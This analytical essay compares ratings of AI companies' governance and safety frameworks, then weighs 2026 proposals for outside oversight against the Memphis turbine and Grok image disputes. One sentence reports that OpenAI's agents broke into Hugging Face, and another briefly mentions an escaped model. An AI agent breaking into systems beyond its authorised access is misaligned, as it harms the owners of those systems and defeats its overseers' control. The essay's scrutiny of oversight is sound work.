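The governance domain mostly covers whistleblowing. Three of its four indicators assess whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The last column of the table gives the policy quality score, which the institute built from 29 items based largely on international standards. No company earned points for tracking whether its reporting system works or for having an outsider certify it.

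The remaining indicator covers legal structure. The graders received several paragraphs on Anthropic and OpenAI, but Meta's entry was only "For-profit company", with no mention of Mark Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes. Anthropic's entry repeated a 2025 statement that its trust would eventually elect most of the board, although the trust had gained that right in February 2026. The graders may well have known more than the evidence sheet contained. Questions about who can approve or halt a model fall under a different domain, safety frameworks.

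### Sixty-five criteria for safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each framework gets one of seven marks, from 0% to 100%, on each criterion. The criteria fall into four dimensions worth 25% each: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

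Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Scores for governance alone ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% overall and 75% on governance if it adopted the best provision any rival had published on each criterion. They suggest that other industries already have good governance practices that AI companies have not adopted, which seems right. But a weakness of the method is that a company could earn the 75% by copying other companies' sentences.

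### One score worked through

A July 2025 sheet from the Future of Life Institute, now of historical interest only, uses the same criteria and shows how a score comes about. Anthropic earned 25% for involving internal audit and 75% for involving external auditors. The two items count equally, so its audit score was

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 75% = 50%.

Audit makes up a fifth of the governance dimension, which is a quarter of the total, so Anthropic's 50% for audit added 2.5 percentage points to its overall score. The newest marks for the same items come from Stelling and colleagues' study, revised in 2026. The table gives the marks for internal audit and external auditors, and their average.

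| Company | July 2025 | Newest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25%, 75%: 50% | 25%, 75%: 50% |
| OpenAI | 0%, 75%: 37.5% | 0%, 50%: 25% |
| xAI | 0%, 50%: 25% | 10%, 10%: 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 0%, 10%: 5% | 10%, 10%: 10% |
| Meta | 0%, 10%: 5% | 0%, 10%: 5% |

Even Anthropic's newest ratings are based on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises an outside review about once a year, but the review still covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures keep people safe.

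SaferAI measured how much Anthropic had promised in writing, so its 50% rating for auditing does not mean that the auditing is half as good as it should be. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) told readers that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI invited that reading by referring to implementation in its own scale.

### Directors with AI skills

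ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers ordinary American companies, most of which use AI and don't build it. ISS advises investors on how to vote their shares. In January 2026 it found that 481 of 3,048 listed companies, or 16%, disclosed at least one director with AI skills. Only 275 disclosed an AI policy and 245 disclosed that the board oversees AI. Even if every company with a policy also had a skilled director,

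481 − 275 = 206

companies would have the skill without a disclosed policy.

Disclosing a director's skill shows that the company thinks investors want to hear about it, and that the director may be better able to question management. It doesn't show how much the director knows, because companies describe their own directors. It also doesn't show whether the director sits on the committee that handles AI or can persuade other directors. Paul Christiano knows far more about AI alignment than most directors in the industry, but he has one of eleven votes on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

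### Documents or conduct

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they rate only documents. They gave xAI 75% for reporting its risks to the public, but noted elsewhere that xAI had released Grok 4 without the safety report its framework had led people to expect. Google DeepMind's score for having a committee that advises management fell from 90% to 10% after the company replaced the names of three councils in its framework with "appropriate governance function", though the councils may still meet as before.

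The AI Safety Index considers companies' conduct as well as their written policies. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored nearly as well as those of the top-rated companies, but graders marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

Much of the index still depends on companies' written policies and statements. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Google DeepMind's score of 5.6 for its whistleblowing policy is based largely on the company's survey answers, because the policy is not public. OpenAI received 10 out of 10 both for acknowledging reports within a week and for giving feedback within three months, but those deadlines are for misconduct reports, although safety concerns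 matter most here.

### How far the graders agree

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the graders agreed. A C could mean that every grader chose C, or that half chose A and half chose F. The written comments show at least one disagreement, over DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some graders found too little evidence to assess these companies, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation.

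The overall scores look more precise than they are. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, enough to lower its grade from a C+ to a C. The institute's report lists 2.28 as a C in its table but as a C+ in its text. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the grades are averaged expert opinions, not audit results.

SaferAI's ratings are easier to check because it publishes a reason, and usually a quotation, for each of its 780 marks. Two of its researchers each scored different dimensions, and two more reviewed the results. This makes the marks consistent, but it doesn't show whether a separate team would reach the same ones. The *OpenAI Report Card* is even easier to check because its publisher compares one company against specific commitments that anyone can look up.

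The two ratings depend heavily on the choice of evidence. On speaking up, SaferAI gave xAI 75% and OpenAI 25%, while the institute gave xAI's whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10 and OpenAI's 5.4. SaferAI looked only at the safety frameworks, and OpenAI sets out most of its whistleblowing rules in another document.

### Scores after a known failure

The record here is mixed, and there are too few events to settle much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI a B for current harms. That August, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company over ChatGPT's conversations with him. The institute's December *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) gave OpenAI a C- for current harms, but the company's overall score rose from 2.10 to 2.31 because gains in other domains outweighed the fall.

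xAI already had an F for current harms in December, so the flood of sexualised Grok images a few weeks later could not lower it. Its overall grade did fall from D to F. The graders cited the images, but xAI had also stopped answering the survey, and the published grades don't separate the two effects.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C in July 2025 to B- a year later. In between, the company dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. One grader thought this had damaged every company's framework. Others presumably gave more weight to the new outside reviews and regular risk reports.

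Any such rating can miss events that are not yet widely known or that happen after its evidence is collected. In July 2025, xAI had the same C- for governance as OpenAI, although it had given up its benefit-corporation status 14 months earlier. The press had not yet noticed the change. In 2026, the institute stopped collecting evidence five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its report named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment. But the report also urged OpenAI to assess models before, rather than after, using them widely inside the company.

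### Who funds the raters

The Future of Life Institute is funded by donations. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper in 2021. Musk's donation does not seem to have improved the institute's ratings of his company, xAI.

The institute's campaigning is a bigger concern than its donors. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both indicators are defensible, but the first means a company can lose marks for disagreeing with its rater about policy.

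SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. It then ranked G42 third overall and second on governance, which may only mean that G42 took good advice. ISS sells data and voting advice to investors, and a sister business sells governance services to the companies that ISS rates. Critics have attacked this arrangement for years.

### What the scores leave out

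None of the index's 37 indicators covers electricity, water or a company's ability to meet its financial commitments. The institute acknowledges that its current-harms domain misses environmental costs. The index covers the use of people's likenesses indirectly, through indicators on watermarks and major incidents, which is how the Grok images were counted in xAI's grade. One indicator, on user privacy, covers data protection.

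SaferAI's criteria deal with catastrophic risk and cover none of these subjects. ISS notes that many shareholder proposals on AI concern data centres and their energy use, but its count of policies and skilled directors doesn't measure either. A company could therefore get an A on any of these ratings and still leave a whole region's electricity bill unpaid.

### From "is there a policy?" to "who can stop this?"

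OpenAI's rank varies the most with what is being measured. Its whistleblowing policy ranks third in the index, behind those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the company also ranks third on governance in SaferAI's study, behind Anthropic and G42. It could reasonably be ranked first on the power to halt a release.

| Company | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | SaferAI's mark for a board committee on risk | Who outside management can halt a release |
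|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 25% | The full board, most of whose directors the trust elects |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 0% | Its framework names no one |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 90% | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

The index records one further power of Anthropic's trust. Under the April 2026 version of the company's safety policy, the board and the trust must both approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky. The trust generally has no say over releases, and this exception is narrow because management judges how heavily the decision depends on that argument and the company can rewrite the policy.

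SaferAI's 90% for OpenAI needs the same caution as its other marks. SaferAI also gave 90% to Naver, a South Korean internet company, because Naver's framework gives the final decision to its board or risk committee. OpenAI's mark also does not reflect the overlap between the two boards, with nine Foundation directors also sitting on the company's board. Zico Kolter's account that the committee has used its power is a better reason to put OpenAI first.

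OpenAI's lead applies only to models, because the committee's power doesn't extend to data centres.

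## Proposals for stronger public safeguards, compared

Most safeguards proposed in 2026 would also cover models but not data centres. The weakest, the White House accord of September 29, is already in place. Under it, six companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and give a board committee oversight of the results. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it is not legally enforceable.

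The proposals that go further differ mainly in who would hold the power, what that person could see and stop, who would pay, and how much of each proposal would need a new law.

### A supervisor who can say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, begin with people instead of models. In their view, someone controls an AI system only if that person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and has something to lose by failing to act. The power to warn, audit or publish doesn't count. They propose three measures:

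- **A named person on every consequential decision.** Before the company acts, it records who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether it could still undo the decision. The supervisor reads the full record and the public gets a summary. Each AI agent also gets a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.
- **A supervisor inside the company.** The supervisor's team has an employee's access and can halt three things: a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of capability, and agents operating outside an isolated test environment.
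- **Two published times.** For each new generation of models, the company reports how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to check. It also announces in advance which checks it must finish before its next step.

Companies would pay the supervisors through a common fund run by an independent body, so no company could cut off its own supervisor's pay. Supervisors would not report to the chief executive.

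Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a plan in three stages. For now they ask only for publication, which any company could begin next week without a new law. Next, a contract would give the supervisor the power to stop work. It would take effect only when enough companies had signed, so that the first signatory didn't slow down alone. Legislation would follow, because a company that stood to lose years of work from a stop could leave the contract or move the work abroad. Banking supervision in the United States grew in a similar way. New York's clearing house examined its member banks and suspended failing ones before any statute required it.

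The most useful part is the test for a company's answers, which requires each answer to include a named person, a date, a number, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI would come closest to passing. Zico Kolter chairs the committee that can halt a release, its authority dates from September 2024, and it has formally requested two delays. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that no laboratory has yet described who outside the company can stop anything. This overlooks the committee, although most of its original members also sit on OpenAI's board.

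A company could start publishing next week, but publication alone would not stop anything, so it reaches only the first step of the maturity scale. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the published times are also easy to manipulate, for instance by starting the building clock late. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

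### Amodei's plan for Congress

Dario Amodei wants to go straight to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on November 30, sets out five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed private firms would test the most advanced models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
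- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A much stronger new model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days.
- The government could block training or release when a model's abilities passed a threshold and the company's safeguards had not kept up.

The waiting period is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A qualified agency could extend the wait.

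A fixed wait is easy to enforce because nobody can dispute a date. But if an outside team needs 100 days to check a new model, a 60-day wait would end 40 days too early and a 90-day wait 10 days too early. The rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would require the company to finish the checks first, however long they took. The agency's power to extend the wait therefore matters as much as the number of days in the statute.

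Anthropic now applies a 14-day wait to itself, with an exemption for safety research. That is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require. The company also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could fall behind its competitors, which is a good reason for a law that binds every company.

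The law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If each generation of models were delayed by a full 90 days and nothing else changed, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. The real loss would be smaller, because companies could continue research with older models while they waited. Amodei also wants to protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

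Extending such a limit to China by treaty would be much harder. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the idea with the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American companies could tell the difference, so the waiting period depends on them, but neither the United States nor China has evaluators in the other's laboratories.

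Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) gives more detail on enforcement. An agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One option would require the agency to persuade a judge first, though it could act provisionally against an imminent catastrophe. Another would let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, or on a finding of significant danger by the company or an independent evaluator, not on its own opinion of the risk. These limits would make it hard for an official to punish a company out of spite, but the agency would depend heavily on the evaluator's honesty and skill.

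Amodei's critics disagree about whether his plan does too little or too much. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies could easily game the risk reports. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one of its own. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a ban or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

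The prospects for regulation in Congress may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

### OpenAI's blueprint and licensed verifiers

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would give the federal evaluator, CAISI, an early look at the most capable models but no power to block them. It would also require periodic technical assessments of the largest developers by CAISI-certified firms. The assessments would cover highly capable models that a company uses only internally, the security of its models, and its progress toward AI that improves itself. Developers would pay for their own assessments, and taxpayers would fund CAISI.

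The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the blueprint. First, a company could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff, and Congress could weaken it by cutting the agency's budget. Second, the blueprint relies on a private assessment industry that barely exists. With only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government team might start sooner.

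On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman went further, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. As reported in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios, they did not settle who would judge the proof.

One proposal, which its supporters call a regulatory market, is for the government to set the safety results it wants and license private firms to check for them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these firms. Private firms can pay more than the government for scarce specialists and can change their tests quickly. But AI companies will tend to choose the most lenient firm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the rating agencies that gave top grades to their mortgage securities, and many of those securities later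 failed.

Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign good ones to companies at random in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund could pay them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for raising urgent concerns.

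These conditions are hard to meet because the field is small. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is accurate, Accenture would struggle to pass the forum's test. The magazine also alleges that METR gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. That tie is looser than a contract, and METR has published findings that Anthropic disliked, but a public agency would have fewer such ties.

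The legal protection a company gets from certification also matters. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that did not pass, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a licensed body had certified their models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Amodei's position is better because he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed every safety rule.

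Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. The bill takes the provisions on frontier models from a 269-page draft that the two had negotiated earlier. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He argues that the costs are fixed, so large laboratories can absorb them but small ones can't. In August he called an earlier idea for a federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026),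 he predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China pulled ahead.

Sacks is right about fixed costs. Suppose that a resident team of 30 examiners costs $15 million a year. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $68 billion a year, that comes to

$15 million ÷ $68 billion ≈ 0.02% of revenue.

The same team would cost a start-up earning $50 million 30% of its revenue, but Anthropic's framework would exempt the start-up. The framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company earning just over $500 million would pay about 3% of its revenue for the team, which is noticeable but not ruinous.

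The exemption weakens Sacks's argument but does not refute it. Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train and suggests adding a threshold based on capability, which could eventually cover smaller companies. Safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. A high threshold would exempt those models, but lowering it to include them would also bring in smaller companies, as Sacks fears.

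The charge of self-interest fits some proposals better than others. OpenAI's blueprint would override state laws on frontier safety without letting the federal evaluator stop anything, so a company could prefer it to the present rules for selfish reasons. Amodei's proposal would let states pass stricter laws, keep lawsuits available, and slow his own company. This doesn't prove good motives, but a company seeking protection from competition would have little need for a 90-day limit on its own research.

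Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's point about speed still holds for aircraft and drugs, whose approval can take years. But Amodei proposes a wait of weeks, which would limit only the use of a new model in research on its successors.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, also objects that Amodei thinks a lot about how to control AI but not at all about how to control the regulators who could switch it off. This is a reasonable criticism of the November essay, but it is unfair to Anthropic's June framework, which includes judges and a list of violations.

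### Public directors, golden shares and bank examiners

A government can also gain power inside a private company by appointing some of its directors. Congress created Comsat in 1962 to build a commercial satellite network. Investors owned it, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors with the Senate's approval. Stockholders elected the other twelve, and at first six of those represented telephone and telegraph companies.

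Comsat succeeded as a business. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and helped found Intelsat, the international network. The presidential directors probably deserve little of the credit. They had no veto and no separate duty to the public, and the other directors could outvote them four to one. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated Comsat's prices and approved its financing, was a much stronger check.

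Like an AI company, Comsat combined private investors with a public purpose, but Congress gave Comsat its privileged position and could attach conditions to it. Anthropic and OpenAI received no comparable monopoly. One public director on Anthropic's seven-member board would have about the same share of the votes as Comsat's three public directors had. That director would learn a great deal but would normally have to keep it confidential.

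A golden share gives its holder a veto over listed decisions, usually without any claim on profits. The US government obtained one in June 2025, when it approved the purchase of US Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel for about $14.9 billion. US Steel needs the president's consent to cut the promised investment, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or shift production abroad, and it faces limits on closing plants. The president can also appoint a director.

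The golden share's veto power worked within three months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told the company that the president would use his rights to prevent it. That puts the golden share at the top of the maturity scale. The case also shows how political such a veto can be, because the dispute was about jobs in one town while the formal justification was national security.

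AI companies already use similar stock. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares and the single Class T share of Anthropic's trust give special powers to a chosen holder, and Delaware law would let a company issue such a share to a public body. The difficulty is getting a company to agree. Nippon Steel had a reason to agree because it needed federal approval for its purchase. The attorneys general had similar leverage when OpenAI restructured in 2025, and they used it to obtain a contract instead of a share. Where the government lacks such leverage, Congress would have to pass a law.

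Ordinary public shares are less useful as a safeguard. In August 2025 the government turned grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake of that size in Anthropic would be worth about $150 billion at its listing price. Taxpayers would share in the profits, but the Treasury would lose money whenever another agency held back a model.

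Resident bank examiners have the strongest record. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams at the largest ones all year and funds them through compulsory fees on banks. If informal warnings fail, regulators can issue orders, impose fines and restrict a bank's business. In February 2018, after a scandal over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its 2017 size of about $1.95 trillion in assets. It lifted the limit in June 2025.

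Examiners also miss problems, or see them and do too little. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on derivatives trades in 2012 while roughly 65 OCC examiners worked inside the bank. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The Swiss regulator had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years when that bank failed the same month.

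Bank supervision is a useful guide for overseeing AI companies, because both banks and AI companies take risks that outsiders can't see and that could harm people who never dealt with them. But bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, while there is no agreed number for how safe an AI model is, so AI examiners would have to rely more on their own judgement.

### The proposals against two disputes

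xAI was at the centre of two of the worst disputes outside the field of catastrophic risk: the gas turbines it ran without an air permit in Memphis, and the sexualised images that Grok made of real people. The last two columns of the table estimate whether each proposal, had it been in force, would have changed the outcome.

| Proposal | Who holds the power | What they can stop | Who pays | What must change in law | Memphis turbines | Grok's images |
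|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Can Say No?* | A supervisor in each company | Large training runs, powerful releases, agents outside tests | A common industry fund | Nothing at first, then a statute | No | Probably not, though a record would name who approved the feature |
| Amodei's plan | A federal agency | Training, release or internal use of dangerous models | Companies or government, not settled | An act of Congress | No | No, but state laws and lawsuits would remain |
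| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, as an adviser | Nothing | Government for CAISI, companies for audits | An act of Congress | No | No |
| Licensed verifiers | Private firms under government licence | Whatever the law makes conditional on a certificate | Companies | A licensing law | No | Yes, if the tests covered such images |
| Public directors | A minority of the board | Nothing alone | The company | The company's consent or a statute | No | No |
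| Golden share | The president or an agency | Decisions on an agreed list | Mostly the government's own staff costs | The company's consent or a statute | Only if the list covered it and the president wanted to act | The same |
| Resident examiners | A public agency | Breaches of law and unsafe practices | A compulsory levy | A statute | Earlier disclosure, perhaps a halt | Yes, with a rule to apply |

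The proposals written for AI do worst on these two cases because they concentrate on catastrophes. That focus is defensible, since an escaped model could do far more damage than a row of turbines, but the proposals would do almost nothing for a family living near the turbines. How a golden share would be used in these cases depends on who is president, and Trump supports the rapid expansion of data centres.

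### One design for both cases

No single proposal handles both disputes well. A combined design could take the signed record from Rosenbacke and colleagues, the examiner and compulsory levy from banking, and the temporary order with court review from Anthropic's framework. It would work in five steps:

1. A statute lists the decisions that need a record. The list includes generating power on site and launching a tool that alters pictures of real people.
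2. A named executive signs the record before the company acts and attaches the permits or test results.
3. A resident examiner, whom the agency assigns and the levy pays, checks the record against what the company is doing.
4. The examiner sends evidence of a problem to whoever already has authority over it, such as a county health department or a state attorney general.
5. The agency can halt an apparent breach of law for up to 14 days, and a judge must approve anything longer.

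Before switching on its turbines in Memphis in 2024, xAI would have had to record how many there were and why it had no air permit. The examiner would have passed this record to the county. But the county did not think xAI needed a permit, so the agency would have had weak grounds to halt the turbines, and they would probably have run anyway.

The residents would still have been better off, because they would have had an official turbine count and the county's reasoning from the start, instead of relying on an aerial count. They could also have appealed months earlier. The design would have had more effect across the state line in Southaven, because a federal examiner's authority extends beyond Tennessee. After the federal permit rule of January 2026, the agency could have ordered a halt there.

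With Grok, the executive would have had to attach tests showing how the tool responded to requests to undress real people. A tester with photographs of a few willing colleagues could have found the fault in an afternoon. Suppose that xAI had launched the tool anyway and the agency had halted it after two days of the nine-day surge. If Grok made images at an even rate, the halt would have prevented about

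7/9 × 1.8 million ≈ 1.4 million

of the sexualised images of women that The New York Times estimated. This assumes that users would not have moved to another tool.

The agency would also have needed a law to apply, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act probably doesn't cover many of these pictures. Congress would have to require reasonable safeguards against making sexualised images of real people without consent. American courts are suspicious of any order that stops speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case. A 14-day limit followed by a judge's decision fits that principle, but a court might still find the halt too broad.

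The design leaves out household electricity prices, because examiners inside an AI company have no control over a regional power market. State regulators would still need large-load tariffs and rules on new generation.

### What the combined design would cost

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. xAI reportedly built the first stage of its Memphis data centre in 122 days, so one 14-day halt would have added about 11%. A company that releases models every few weeks can lose most of its lead over a rival in two weeks. Examiners will also halt some things that turn out to be harmless. A company should be able to appeal within days, and the agency should have to publish how many of its halts judges overturned.

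Secrecy is harder to evaluate. Bank examiners get candid answers partly because the law keeps their reports confidential, and an AI examiner would see trade secrets and security flaws. But secrecy also hides bad government decisions. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know how the government vets their models. The combined design should immediately publish every halt and its legal basis, and withhold only the technical details. Listed companies would often have to disclose a serious halt to investors anyway.

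Political interference has already happened under weaker rules. When the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, the company replied that rival models could do the same things and that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the government's reversals are bad for investors and do not improve security. LawAI, a legal research group, objects that the company got no due process.

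A judge and a published standard would prevent the crudest abuses, but they couldn't force an agency to act. A president could protect a friendly company by appointing an agency head who would never order a halt. State lawsuits are the best protection against that, so a federal law that barred them would make the examiners much less valuable.

Capture would probably develop slowly, through people more than through the wording of the law. Examiners who spend years in one company's offices come to share its assumptions, and some will want jobs there. For this reason, outside reviewers advised the OCC in 2013 to reconsider basing examiners inside banks. An AI regulator could move examiners between companies every few years and ban them from taking jobs at a company they had recently examined. But a newly assigned examiner would need months to learn how a company trains its models, and would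 have to rely on the company's staff to explain it.
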